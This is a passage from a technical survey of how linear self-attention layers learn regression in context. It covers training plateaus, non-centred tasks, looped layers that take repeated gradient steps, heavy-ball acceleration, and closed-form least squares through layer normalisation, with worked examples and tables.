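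The blocks p and b then stay at zero because of the sign symmetry that Mahankali and colleagues used in their proof. Since w and −w are equally likely, the gradients for p and b average to zero. The remaining weights follow

dA/dt = cΛ² − c²ΓΛAΛ,

dc/dt = tr(Λ²Aᵀ) − c tr(ΓΛAΛAᵀ),

and both right-hand sides are zero when cA = Γ⁻¹, the minimiser from the earlier proofs.

These equations also conserve the difference c² − ‖A‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ and taking the trace gives the same expression as multiplying the second by c, so c² and ‖A‖² change at the same rate. Their difference is zero for the required starting weights, which are therefore called balanced.

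Because of balance, if c fell to zero, A would too, and the loss would equal that of always predicting zero. The limit on c₀ ensures that the loss starts below that value, and the loss cannot rise during training, so the layer never reaches this bad stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show that, away from zero, the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss (a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality), so training cannot stop before the minimum.

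Balance also determines how scale is divided between P and Q. With N = 20 and d = 10, training ends at c = 1.43 and A = 0.45 times the identity, although any c and multiple of the identity whose product is 20/31 would predict equally well.

Training can fail without the theorem's starting conditions. In one dimension, if a layer starts with c = 0.1 and A = −0.1, both numbers shrink to zero and the layer never learns. This case is exceptional because even a slight difference between their magnitudes lets the layer escape, but the theorem does not cover arbitrary random starts, which Zhang and colleagues left to future work.

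### One abrupt drop or several

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, tracked training from start to finish on the same kind of data, for multi-head layers with small initial weights. They found that the course of training depends on whether the key and query matrices are merged, even though merging them need not affect what the layer can compute.

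Suppose first that they are merged, so each head h has one matrix A_h and one number c_h. The prediction, Σ c_h sᵀA_h x_q / N, is linear in the d² products of an entry of s and an entry of x_q. The layer is therefore equivalent to a two-layer linear network with those products as inputs, the A_h as its first layer and the c_h as its second. The gradient is zero for only two prediction rules, the rule that always predicts zero and the rule at the global minimum of the loss. The first is unstable, so a layer with small starting weights stays near it for a while and then moves away abruptly.

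For white inputs (Λ = I), Zhang, Singh and colleagues solved the time course. The solution is easiest to derive for one head whose A starts as a multiple of the identity, A = αI. Balance requires c = √d α, and the product u = cα then obeys

du/dt = 2√d u(1 − γu), with γ = (N + d + 1)/N.

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = u₀e^(2√d t) / (1 + γu₀(e^(2√d t) − 1)).

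With d = 4 and N = 32, as in their simulations, and training started at c = 0.01, u reaches half its final value at t = 2.4 and takes only 1.1 time units to climb from 10% to 90%. Starting at c = 0.0001 roughly doubles the time to reach half, to 4.7, but the climb is just as steep. Because u grows at a steady exponential rate from the beginning, the sudden drop in loss does not imply a sudden change inside the layer.

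Extra heads add little here because a similar conservation law makes the matrices A_h become nearly parallel, so the heads differ only in scale. Simulations with eight heads confirmed this.

Working Transformers keep the key and query matrices separate. In the simplest version, each of these matrices has a single row per head, k_h or q_h, and A_h = k_h q_hᵀ. With at least d heads, the layer can still produce any matrix it could before, but the gradient now vanishes for 2ᵈ different prediction rules. Each rule corresponds to a subset S of the eigenvectors e_i of Λ, and the heads add up to

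Σ c_h k_h q_hᵀ = Σ e_i e_iᵀ/γ_i, with i running over S.

Here λ_i and γ_i are the eigenvalues of Λ and Γ for e_i, so the right-hand side is Γ⁻¹ with all other directions deleted.

From small starting weights, training visits only d + 1 of these rules. It begins with the empty set and adds one eigenvector at a time, in order of decreasing input variance. The loss stays on a plateau until another head takes up the next direction, and then drops. With m directions learned, the average squared error is

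tr(Λ) − Σ λ_i²/γ_i, with i running from 1 to m.

For the head that is growing, Zhang, Singh and colleagues assume that its key and query rows align with e_i and that all three factors have the same size v. Then

dv/dt = λ_i²v²(1 − γ_i v³).

This assumption rests on simulations and partial derivations, not a full proof, but it works well. With d = 4, N = 32, five heads and input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the error formula gives plateaus at 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final value of 0.13. Six runs with these settings from different random starts matched these levels, and the value weights in one run closely followed the numerical solution for v.

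On the plateau after m drops, the layer approximately performs principal component regression with m components, which fits a linear rule using only the m directions in which the inputs vary most. The match is exact only for long contexts. The layer also stores the components in its weights, whereas the ordinary method computes them from the data at hand.

### A worked example with two directions

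The earlier layer, with input variances 4 and 1 and N = 20, has γ₁ = 4.45 and γ₂ = 1.3. The gradient vanishes at four prediction rules, and training from small weights reaches three of them. The table shows what each does on average with contexts generated by w = (2, −1), but the errors are averaged over all w.

| Stage | Directions learned | Average estimate of (2, −1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
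| Start | None | (0, 0) | 5 |
| Middle plateau | Variance 4 | (1.80, 0) | 1.40 |
| End | Both | (1.80, −0.77) | 0.64 |

The fourth rule uses only the direction with variance 1. It has an error of 4.23, and training skips it.

If two heads start aligned with the two directions, each with v₀ = 0.01, the first direction reaches half its final strength after about 6 time units and the second after about 99. Near zero, dv/dt is about λ²v², so v takes about 1/(λ²v₀) time units to grow substantially. The layer therefore spends most of its training on the middle plateau. Someone who stopped training there could easily conclude that the layer had finished learning and couldn't use the second input.

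With key and query merged and equally small starting weights, solving the equations for A and c numerically gives about 0.25 and 1.6 time units instead. The times differ for two reasons. First, a product of two small factors grows exponentially, so starting ten times smaller adds only a fixed delay, whereas with three factors it makes the wait ten times longer. Second, merged heads share c between all directions, so once the first direction has made c large, the second learns quickly and there is no middle plateau.

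Real heads usually fall between these extremes because their key and query matrices have several rows (R) that share one value weight. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained layers with d = 8 and different values of R. Training had eight plateaus with R = 1, four clear ones with R = 2, and only two with R = 4. The long plateaus occur when a new head has to grow from near-zero weights, while further directions within an active head follow with little delay. All of these layers still ended at the same minimum.

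### Exact solutions for related layers

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, found plateaus in the training of a layer with merged key and query matrices. Their labels are vectors, y = Wx, so the number c becomes a d × d matrix and each direction can have its own value weight. They assume long contexts and a small learning rate, and they set the blocks corresponding to p and b to zero. They also assume that the task matrices W and the layer's weights all have the same eigenvectors as the input covariance.

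Under these assumptions, each direction i has one value weight and one key-query weight. If the two start equal, their product a_i follows

da_i/dt = 2λ_i²a_i(1 − γ_i a_i),

with time measured so that the learning rate and the number of tasks drop out. This is the same logistic equation as for white inputs, but now with a separate speed for each direction. If both weights start at 0.01, the two directions in the worked example reach half strength at t = 0.24 and t = 4.5, with a clear plateau in between. Sharing a value weight between directions therefore seems to matter as much as merging key and query.

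In Mainali and Teixeira's simulations, the weights, the loss and the final solution closely matched the formulas, and the difference between the summed squares of the two sets of weights stayed constant, as it should. The solution is slightly less exact than the title suggests, because the covariance measured in a finite context has off-diagonal entries. These weakly couple the directions, so the equations separate completely only as N grows.

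Mainali and Teixeira hypothesise that nonlinear Transformers also learn in stages whose timing depends on the statistics of the data. They look for such stages in the curvature of the loss and weight-norm curves and in measures of how many directions the weight matrices effectively use. They apply these measures to an attention-only network in which in-context learning appears suddenly, and to a network that learns modular arithmetic. The second network shows grokking, meaning it does well on new examples only long after fitting the training set.

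The hypothesis is reasonable, but the linear theory does not imply it. Many processes can produce a plateau followed by a drop, and the match with the arithmetic network's loss curve is only qualitative. The linear model also cannot explain grokking directly, because it trains on fresh contexts and its equations contain no gap between training and test error.

The model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) has no abrupt drop at all. It fixes the value matrix at the identity, so c = 1, p = 0 and the prediction is linear in the d(d + 1) trainable entries of A and b. With these entries in a vector θ, gradient flow on a finite set of prompts with weight decay becomes

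dθ/dt = g − Hθ,

where the prompts determine the vector g, and the matrix H up to the weight-decay term. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, the weights approach their final value in proportion to e^(−ht).

Learning in this model is fastest at the start, even from zero weights. For white inputs and unlimited prompts, for example, fixing c = 1 replaces the logistic equation with du/dt = 1 − γu, which has no initial plateau. So the plateau in the other models comes from multiplying trained factors together, not from the regression task.

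This solution, unlike the others, covers a limited number of prompts, so it can describe memorisation. With ten prompts and d = 10, there are 110 weights, so the data leave at least 100 directions of θ undetermined. In gradient-descent simulations, the training and test errors followed the predictions, both in this case and with 100 prompts.

The formula also predicts how long the error peak at about d² prompts takes to develop. With b set to zero and no weight decay, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H at that number of prompts was about 10⁻⁷, so the weights along its eigenvector need on the order of ten million time units to settle. Stopping training earlier should keep those weights small and avoid most of the peak.

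### Tasks that are not centred on zero

All the convergence results so far assume that the rules average to zero. Zhang, Singh and colleagues briefly tested a case where they don't, with one fixed rule in 60% of the training prompts and random rules in the rest. The layer first stored the fixed rule in its weights and only later learned to use the context. A fixed rule also breaks the sign symmetry that kept p and b at zero, because w and −w are no longer equally likely.

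Suppose more generally that the rules are Gaussian with mean m. A sensible learner would start its gradient step from m instead of zero, and estimate

m + Aᵀ(s − Mm)/N.

In the running example, let m = (2, 0). The residual labels are then 0, −1 and −1, and a step of size 1/2 from m gives the weights (1.83, −0.33). These weights predict 2.17 for the query (1, −1). A step from zero predicts 0.5, and the true answer is 3.

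A linear layer can produce the correction −Mm by setting p = −cm, but it cannot add mᵀx_q, because every term of its prediction includes a sum over the context and the query's label slot starts at zero. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024) proved in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* that, as a result, the best linear layer's error exceeds that of the best step from m by at least 2/(3(N + 1)) times mᵀΛm.

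For standard Gaussian inputs with N = d = 10 and no noise, the best step from m has an error of 5.24. A second bound in the theorem shows that the linear layer's error is at least 0.083‖m‖² higher. A plain step from zero has an error 0.52‖m‖² higher, so the best linear layer's extra error is between these two values. This extra error shrinks like 1/N because a long context determines the rule whatever the starting point.

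The gradient descent step starts from zero because the experimenters centred the tasks at zero and put a zero in the query's label slot. Real tasks probably have something in common, in which case both choices affect the result. The 2023 theorems remain correct, but this limits what we can conclude from them about in-context learning.

In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the zero in the query's slot in the input with an initial guess, vᵀx_q, where v is a trainable vector. The residual connection carries this guess to the output, and attention adds a correction. With v = m, the layer computes exactly one gradient step from m. The original construction of von Oswald and colleagues also needed a non-zero query slot for any starting rule other than zero.

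Their experiments used N = d = 10 and 5,000 training steps. With a zero in the slot and a non-zero mean m, adding heads reduced the loss until there were d + 1 = 11, and they prove that further heads cannot help. The loss with 11 heads was still higher than that of one gradient step from m, by an amount proportional to ‖m‖². A wrong fixed guess raised the loss in a similar way when the tasks had zero mean. With the trainable guess, a single head matched the loss of the gradient step, and its predictions and their derivatives were also close to those of the gradient step.

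The paper's second theorem is wrong, however. It states that the loss of the unmodified layer has no stationary point when contexts are infinitely long and the mean is non-zero. But with standard Gaussian inputs, p = b = 0, c = 1 and A = I, the layer recovers every rule exactly in this limit. The loss is zero, so its gradient must be zero too. The proof treats the examples in a prompt as independent, although they share the same w. The initial guess therefore matters in short contexts but becomes less important as they grow.

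Xie, Yuan and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the step from m is the best their modified layer can do. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett had modified the layer differently, by adding a linear MLP after the attention. They prove that, for two or more input dimensions, the best predictions their layer can produce come from one preconditioned step from m, which is a plain step for standard Gaussian inputs and rules. Their result also applies to Xie, Yuan and colleagues' layer, because the two layers can produce exactly the same predictions.

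They also prove that gradient flow finds this solution from any starting point if it trains the starting rule and the preconditioner directly. They note that this does not settle what happens in a real layer, where these quantities are products of several weight matrices.

Both groups looked for the effect in larger models. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett trained six-layer GPT-2-style models with d = 20 and N = 40, with and without MLPs.

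| Mean of the rules | Loss with MLPs | Loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in every entry | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 in every entry | 0.013 | 8.871 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the damage, because the non-zero mean also makes the label variance about 100 times larger. Relative to that variance, the error rose nearly fourfold without MLPs and fell with them. This still supports the theory, although these models use softmax attention and the MLPs could be helping in other ways.

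Xie, Yuan and colleagues gave two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, ten labelled examples of sentence similarity. Both models made smaller errors when the prompt also included guesses from a small separate model. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the guesses add information that would help almost any prediction method.

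## One layer applied repeatedly to its own output (2024 to 2026)

A trained linear self-attention layer takes only one gradient step per pass, but applying it repeatedly to its own output allows more steps without more weights.

In a looped layer, the output tokens become the input of the next pass. The one-step construction already suits this because it leaves the current residuals in the label slots. Alternatively, the model appends its current estimate to the prompt as a new token and then processes the longer prompt. This imitates chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

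### A token for the current estimate

A written estimate has to contain the whole weight vector w, so the task becomes *in-context weight prediction*, in which there is no query and the model outputs an estimate of w. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) uses tokens with four parts.

| Part of the token | Example i | Estimate after t steps |
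|---|---|---|
| Input | x_i | 0 |
| Label | y_i | 0 |
| Estimate | 0 | w_t |
| Marker | 0 | 1 |

P and Q now each have four rows and four columns of blocks. Let Q_13 = I, Q_24 = −1 and P_31 = −ηI, with every other block zero. One pass then goes as follows.

1. Q turns the newest estimate token, (0, 0, w_t, 1), into (w_t, −1, 0, 0).
2. The score of example i is therefore x_iᵀw_t − y_i, the error of the current estimate on that example.
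3. P_31 multiplies x_i by −η and puts the result in the estimate part.
4. The layer multiplies these values by the scores, adds them up and divides by N. The residual connection adds w_t.

The new estimate is

w_(t+1) = w_t − a Xᵀ(Xw_t − y), with a = η/N,

which is an ordinary gradient step from w_t. Earlier estimates have zeros in their input and label parts, so their scores are zero and only the newest one matters.

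With noiseless labels, y = Xw and the remaining error is w − w_t = (I − aM)ᵗ w, where M = XᵀX. In the running example, the query (1, −1) is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 1, so the prediction after t steps is 3(1 − (1 − a)ᵗ).

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, a = 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 2.52 | 2.92 |
| Prediction, a = 1/2 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

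The value 1/6 is the best single step for standard Gaussian inputs, and 1/2 is the best step to repeat on this particular context. With a = 1, the prediction is 3 after every step, but the estimates are (3, 0), (0, −3), (6, 3) and so on, getting further from (2, −1) each time. They diverge along (1, 1), where M has eigenvalue 3. This query happens to be orthogonal to that direction, so the prediction doesn't change.

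If the steps converge, they converge to the least-squares solution, which is only desirable when labels are fairly clean. With the noise variance of 10 in the earlier example, repeating the layer would eventually double the error. The theorems below all concern noiseless test labels.

### Training through the loop

Von Oswald and colleagues had repeated a layer trained for one pass, and it diverged unless they shrank its updates. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues instead trained the layer on its prediction after K passes. The inputs have covariance Λ and the rules have covariance Λ⁻¹. They prove that every global minimum has p = 0 and A close to Λ⁻¹, so the loop performs K preconditioned gradient steps. For Λ = I, they also prove that gradient flow gets close to such a minimum.

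The result on global minima assumes that 8Kd²/√N is at most 4^(−K). For two loops and d = 10, this requires more than 650 million examples per prompt. The condition probably reflects the method of proof, because in experiments with d = 5 the matrix A came close to the identity even with fewer examples than dimensions.

More loops make training slower near the end. If the context is very long, with Λ = I and A = αI, the loss with K loops is d(1 − α)^(2K). With ten loops, the loss at α = 0.5 is below a millionth of its starting value, so little gradient remains to move α towards 1. In Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem, the training time needed to reach a loss ξ grows like (1/ξ)^((K−1)/K), whereas with a single pass the loss falls exponentially over training time.

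Huang and colleagues point out that this result does not show that looping helps, because its upper bound on the loss, of order d^(5/2) K4^K/√N, is worse than the d²/N that one step achieves. With sharper estimates for Λ = I, they lower the bound to about (K²d log²d/N)^K, which is enough to show that looping helps.

The experiments had already suggested this. One layer looped K times did about as well as K layers with separate weights. Models trained with two or five loops also kept improving when run for more loops, including on inputs with a different covariance.

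### Training on written steps

Without intermediate steps, the best layer for weight prediction takes the same single gradient step as in the regression task. To teach the layer to take more steps, Huang and colleagues include the successive estimates of gradient descent, at a fixed step size η, in the training prompts. The layer is trained to predict the next estimate at each step, and to predict w after the last one.

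For standard Gaussian inputs, they prove that gradient flow on this loss comes close to the three-block construction, with a final loss smaller than some power of 1/d. The theorem holds when N exceeds d by logarithmic factors, η is between 0.1 and 0.9, and the number of written steps is proportional to log d.

A low training loss does not guarantee good answers, because the layer is given correct estimates during training but uses its own estimates at test time, so its errors could compound. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) therefore treats the layer's training and inference losses separately. Huang and colleagues prove that the errors form a convergent series, even for test inputs with a new covariance, provided that the eigenvalues of that covariance are bounded away from 0 and 2/η.

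In their experiment with d = 10, N = 20 and η = 0.4, the test loss came close to zero with ten written steps and kept falling up to 40. The best possible single step has a loss of 1.77 on the same scale. The experiment shows that a linear layer can learn to copy gradient descent from a teacher, but not that it would learn gradient descent without one. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) studies the same kind of teaching with a limited number of training tasks and noisy labels.

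### Repeating a layer trained for one step

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) trains the layer to estimate w in one pass and uses chain of thought only at test time, when the layer produces further estimates. Training gives P_31 = −Γ⁻¹, with the same Γ as in the regression task, so each step is a gradient step preconditioned by Γ⁻¹.

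This changes the error when test inputs differ from training inputs. With a long context, one pass leaves an error of 1 − t_i/γ_i times the true weight in direction i, where t_i is the test variance and γ_i is the corresponding entry of Γ. Each further pass multiplies the error by the same factor. For the earlier layer, with training variances 4 and 1 and N = 20, the squared prediction errors are as follows:

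| Variances of the test inputs | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1, as in training | 0.09 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 1 and 0.25 (inputs halved) | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 4 | 17.9 | about 9 million |
| 16 and 4 (inputs doubled) | 125 | about 3 billion |

Applying the layer repeatedly reduces the error left by steps that are too small, but it amplifies the error when steps are more than twice the correct size. This risk is greatest in directions along which the training data hardly vary, because Γ⁻¹ is largest there. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning can hurt performance when the training data underrepresent what a test task requires.

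They also show that extra steps can compensate for short training contexts. They define the hardness of the task, h, as the trace of Λ divided by its smallest eigenvalue. In the slowest direction, each step multiplies the error by 1/(1 + N/(1 + h)). Here h = 5, so the factor is 0.23 for a layer trained on N = 20 examples per prompt and 0.55 for one trained on N = 5. Five steps of the layer trained on five examples therefore reduce the error in that direction about as much as two steps of the layer trained on 20.

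### How many steps are useful

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, also limit the number n of training prompts. They fit only P_31, again for a single pass, and let d, N and n grow in proportion. In the regression task the layer needed about d² prompts, but here each prompt supplies d target numbers instead of one, so the relevant number of prompts is on the order of d.

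The error after many steps approaches its limit like t^(−1/2) rᵗ, and everything depends on whether r is below 1. For noiseless labels, their condition for r < 1 simplifies to a minimum number of prompts that depends on N/d:

| Examples per dimension, N/d | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts needed per dimension, n/d | 6 | 38 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

With fewer prompts than this, the error falls at first and then grows, which Takanami and Pehlevan call overthinking. The best number of steps is then finite and grows in inverse proportion to the shortfall in n/d. With enough prompts, the error falls exponentially to zero if N exceeds d, but levels off if N is smaller than d because the context then contains no information about some directions.

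More examples can therefore make long reasoning worse. With n = 10d, the error for contexts of N = d/2 levels off at 0.56 times the error of always predicting zero, while the error for contexts of N = 1.1d eventually diverges.

The trouble near N = d has a simple explanation. In this limit, the eigenvalues of M/N lie between (1 − √(d/N))² and (1 + √(d/N))², and the best single step with unlimited prompts has η = N/(N + d). A step then multiplies the error by factors between −f and f, where

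f = 2√(N/d)/(1 + N/d).

This f is below 1 except at N = d, where it equals 1 and even a tiny error in the learned matrix can cause divergence. Von Oswald and colleagues' layer, which diverged when repeated, had N = d = 10. When N ≠ d, the same η is also the best fixed step size to repeat, so training for one pass doesn't make the repeated layer less accurate. The squared error eventually falls by 11% per step for N = 2d and by 67% for N = 10d.

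The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations agree closely with it. In linear layers with all parameters trained, at d = 50, the error also kept falling, levelled off, or fell and then rose.

### Heavy-ball acceleration

An improvement of 11% per step is slow. The heavy-ball method, an old way to speed up gradient descent, adds part of the previous change to each new one:

w_(t+1) = w_t − a_t Xᵀ(Xw_t − y) + β_t(w_t − w_(t−1)).

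In the running example, take a_0 = 1/2, then a_1 = 2/3 and β_1 = 1/3. The first estimate is (1.5, 0). The second is

(1.5, 0) − (2/3)(0, 1.5) + (1/3)(1.5, 0) = (2, −1),

the exact rule, whereas two gradient steps with a = 1/2 reach only (1.5, −0.75). These coefficients suit eigenvalues of 3 and 1, and a trained layer has to use one set for every prompt. Even so, for N = 2d the best coefficients roughly halve the squared error at each step. Reducing it a hundredfold takes about seven steps instead of 39.

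*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026) shows that a linear layer can learn this method without being trained on examples of it. The first of two training stages uses a gradient-descent teacher, as Huang and colleagues do. In the second, the layer takes its own estimates as input, and the loss is their average squared distance from the true w over all T steps.

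Each estimate token also contains a code for its position. The codes let the layer give earlier estimates scores that depend on position, and the block P_33 copies those estimates into the new one. Multiplying out the surviving blocks gives

w_(t+1) = w_t − aMw_t + c_t s + Σ h_(ℓt) w_ℓ, with ℓ running from 1 to t.

The same a applies at every step, but c_t and h_(ℓt) can change. Heavy-ball coefficients arise from this formula in three steps.

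1. Since s = Mw, every estimate equals a polynomial in M multiplied by w. The polynomial for w_t has degree at most t and no constant term.
2. Among all such polynomials, the one with the lowest average error at each degree obeys a recurrence that links three successive members. That recurrence is the heavy-ball method with its best coefficients.
3. In the layer's polynomial of degree t + 1, only the highest coefficient is constrained. It is c_0(−a)ᵗ, which shrinks quickly because a is below 1 when M includes the factor 1/N. Training can adjust all the lower coefficients, so the result approaches the best polynomial of degree t.

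The layer's estimate t + 1 is therefore close to heavy-ball estimate t. Cai and Cao prove this for the second half of the steps. The theorem has limited practical use because T grows only like (log d)^(1/4), which is below 2 for d = 1,000,000, and N must be at least 10d.

Their experiments go further, with T = 24, N = 2d and d = 12 or 16. After both stages, the layer closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method. After the first stage alone, it performed like gradient descent, and so did a layer without position codes. The codes probably matter because without them the layer has no simple way to add one earlier estimate and subtract another. Skipping the first stage made the gradients overflow.

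"Discover" is fair in the sense that nobody supplied the method, but the architecture allows only methods that combine a gradient term with a weighted sum of earlier estimates. Heavy ball is the most accurate of these after every step. Training therefore found the best algorithm the layer could express, as it did with the single gradient step in 2023.

### Training with more iterations than the task seems to need

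When the loss counts only the final estimate, a layer can fit the training data without learning gradient descent. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, analyse this for unlimited contexts. Suppose the inputs in a prompt all have variance γ, and let Q_13 = uI and P_31 = −vI. Each pass gives

w_(t+1) = w_t − vγ(u w_t − w),

and after k passes from zero the estimate is

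w_k = (1/u)[1 − (1 − uvγ)ᵏ] w.

Gradient descent requires u = 1. When γ is 1 in half of the training prompts and 3 in the others, the estimate is exact for both variances if (1 − uv)ᵏ and (1 − 3uv)ᵏ both equal 1 − u. For even k, setting uv = 1/2 makes the two bases 1/2 and −1/2, so u = 1 − 2^(−k) fits both variances exactly. For odd k, no setting fits both.

The training loss is thus zero for every even k, but the error at other variances, as a fraction of the squared length of w, is not:

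| Passes in training, k | u | Error at γ = 2 | Error at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.00002 | 0.009 |

The layer trained with two passes is correct at γ = 1 and γ = 3 only because it stops after the second pass. If it continued, it would settle at 4/3 of the true rule. Training with more passes moves u towards 1, and Xue and colleagues prove that the error then falls for any test variance between 0 and γ_1 + γ_2 other than the two training values, an improvement that does not show up in the training loss.

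The looped regression layer lacks this shortcut if p = 0. Its label slots contain residuals, so its output stops changing once the residuals reach zero. This may be why Gatmiry and colleagues' two-loop models improved with extra loops.

Xue and colleagues also report the effect in larger models. On a multi-step retrieval task, looped Transformers reached nearly full accuracy after two loops on the type of problem they were trained on, but their accuracy on the other type rose until about 44 loops. The two-variance calculation shows one way this can happen, but not that it is the cause in these models.

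### What the proofs hold fixed

All these theorems simplify the layer before training starts.

| Work | Trained in the convergence proof or analysis | Fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Gatmiry and colleagues | A | p = 0 and the rest of P and Q |
| Huang and colleagues | P_31 and Q_13 | Q_24 = −1; other blocks start at zero |
| Javanmard and colleagues | P_31 | Q_24; Q_13 starts at a matching value |
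| Takanami and Pehlevan | P_31 | Everything else |
| Xue and colleagues | P_31 and Q_13, with shared eigenvectors | Q_24 = −1 and the rest |
| Cai and Cao | All blocks except Q_33, from a special start | Q_33 = 0 |

Multiplying Q by a constant and dividing P by it leaves the layer's output unchanged, and fixing Q_24 removes this freedom. When Huang and colleagues trained all parameters from random values, they found Q_13 = αI, Q_24 = −α and P_31 = −(η/α)I, with everything else near zero. The sign of α depended on the starting weights. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same pattern, and it was much clearer with 200 training prompts than with 20. With no block frozen, Cai and Cao's layer had large entries only in these three blocks, in P_33, and in the block that compares positions. The restrictions therefore seem harmless for standard Gaussian inputs, the only inputs used in these runs.

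*Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, cautions that such guarantees do not extend directly to practical softmax models, though they do extend to a few other tasks. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trained looped models from scratch on classification, with 60 examples in 20 dimensions. The loss fell as the number of loops rose from 5 to 20, and the 20-loop model had the weights needed for normalised gradient descent.

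*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that a looped linear layer with normalisation learns the power method, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. Each loop multiplies the current estimate by the second-moment matrix and rescales it. The layer's outputs converge to those of the power method, while one weight coefficient keeps growing as the square root of training time.

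## Least squares in closed form through layer normalisation (2026)

The linear networks described so far approach the least-squares solution in steps, because their layers can only multiply and add. The exact solution also needs a division. For one input variable, no intercept and two noiseless examples, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it as

ŵ = (x_1y_1 + x_2y_2)/(x_1² + x_2²).

If both inputs double while the labels stay the same, ŵ halves. A stack of linear attention layers of any depth computes a polynomial, and no polynomial follows this rule at every scale, so the stack cannot compute ŵ exactly for all inputs.

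Layer normalisation can supply the missing division. It is a standard part of Transformers, but most theory of linear attention leaves it out. Hagiwara (2026) used it to construct a two-layer network that computes the closed-form least-squares solution for fitting a line, and argued that training can produce a network that works the same way.

### Dividing by normalising

Layer normalisation takes the entries of one token, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Practitioners adopted it because it kept the training of large Transformers numerically stable, but it also changes what a network can compute. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, uses it to amplify signals. Stacked linear layers alone compute only a single linear map, but *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues,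 2024) proves that linear layers of only three neurons, alternating with layer normalisation, can classify any m examples correctly whatever their labels, given a depth proportional to m.

Layer normalisation can divide one entry of a token by another. Suppose the token is (c, e, −e, −c), where c is positive and much larger than e. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is almost exactly c/√2, so normalising turns the second entry into about √2·e/c. For example, normalising (4, 0.02, −0.02, −4) turns 0.02 into 0.0071. Replacing ±4 with ±8 halves the result.

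Akyürek and colleagues introduced this trick of using layer normalisation to divide in 2022. They multiply the divisor by one large constant, divide the dividend by another, and add a filler entry that brings the mean to zero. After normalisation, a fixed rescaling recovers the quotient. Their ridge regression construction uses the trick once per example.

An MLP could approximate the division instead, as Hagiwara (2025) notes in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning*. The 2026 networks have no MLPs, so normalisation is their only operation besides sums and products.

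### A two-layer network for fitting a line

The task is to fit y = θ_0 + θ_1x to N noisy examples and predict the label at x_q. Let x̄ and ȳ be the means of the context inputs and labels, V the variance of the inputs and C their covariance with the labels. Least squares predicts

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(x_q − x̄).

Hagiwara's network has two layers with two heads each, and each token has four entries. Each layer normalises the output of its attention heads before the residual connection adds it to the token. A mask excludes the query from all sums over the context. The construction works as follows, where R is a large constant.

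1. An embedding turns (1, x, y) into (1, x/(RN), y/(RN), f). The filler f makes the mean zero at the next normalisation.
2. The first attention layer adds up each entry over the context and rescales the totals. Its output at every token is approximately (N, −x̄/(√2R), −ȳ/(√2R), −N).
3. The standard deviation of these four numbers is about N/√2. Normalising therefore leaves −x̄/(RN) and −ȳ/(RN) in the middle entries. After the residual connection, the token contains (x − x̄)/(RN) and (y − ȳ)/(RN).
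4. In the second layer, one head multiplies C by the token's centred input and the other outputs V. Their sum is (V, e, −e, −V), where e = C(x − x̄)/(√2RN).
5. Normalising divides e by V/√2. The residual connection then leaves the third entry equal to y − ȳ − (C/V)(x − x̄), divided by RN.

For a context example, this last expression is the residual of the least-squares fit. The query has a zero in place of its label, so its entry is −ŷ/(RN), and the read-out multiplies it by −RN to recover ŷ. The gradient-descent construction also ends with residuals in the context tokens and the negative of the prediction in the query token, but here the residuals come from the finished fit.

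A small example has the points (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6), with a query at x = 4. Here x̄ = 1, ȳ = 3, V = 2/3 and C = 5/3, so the slope is 2.5.

| | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | 2.5(x − x̄) | Third entry at the end, times RN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Example 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Example 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Query | 3 | −3 | 7.5 | −10.5 |

The prediction is 10.5, as least squares requires.

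The construction also avoids a weakness of the trained linear layer, whose matrix A stores the scale of the training inputs. Here the divisor V comes from the prompt. If the inputs double, C doubles and V quadruples, so the slope correctly halves. Changing the context length multiplies C and V by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

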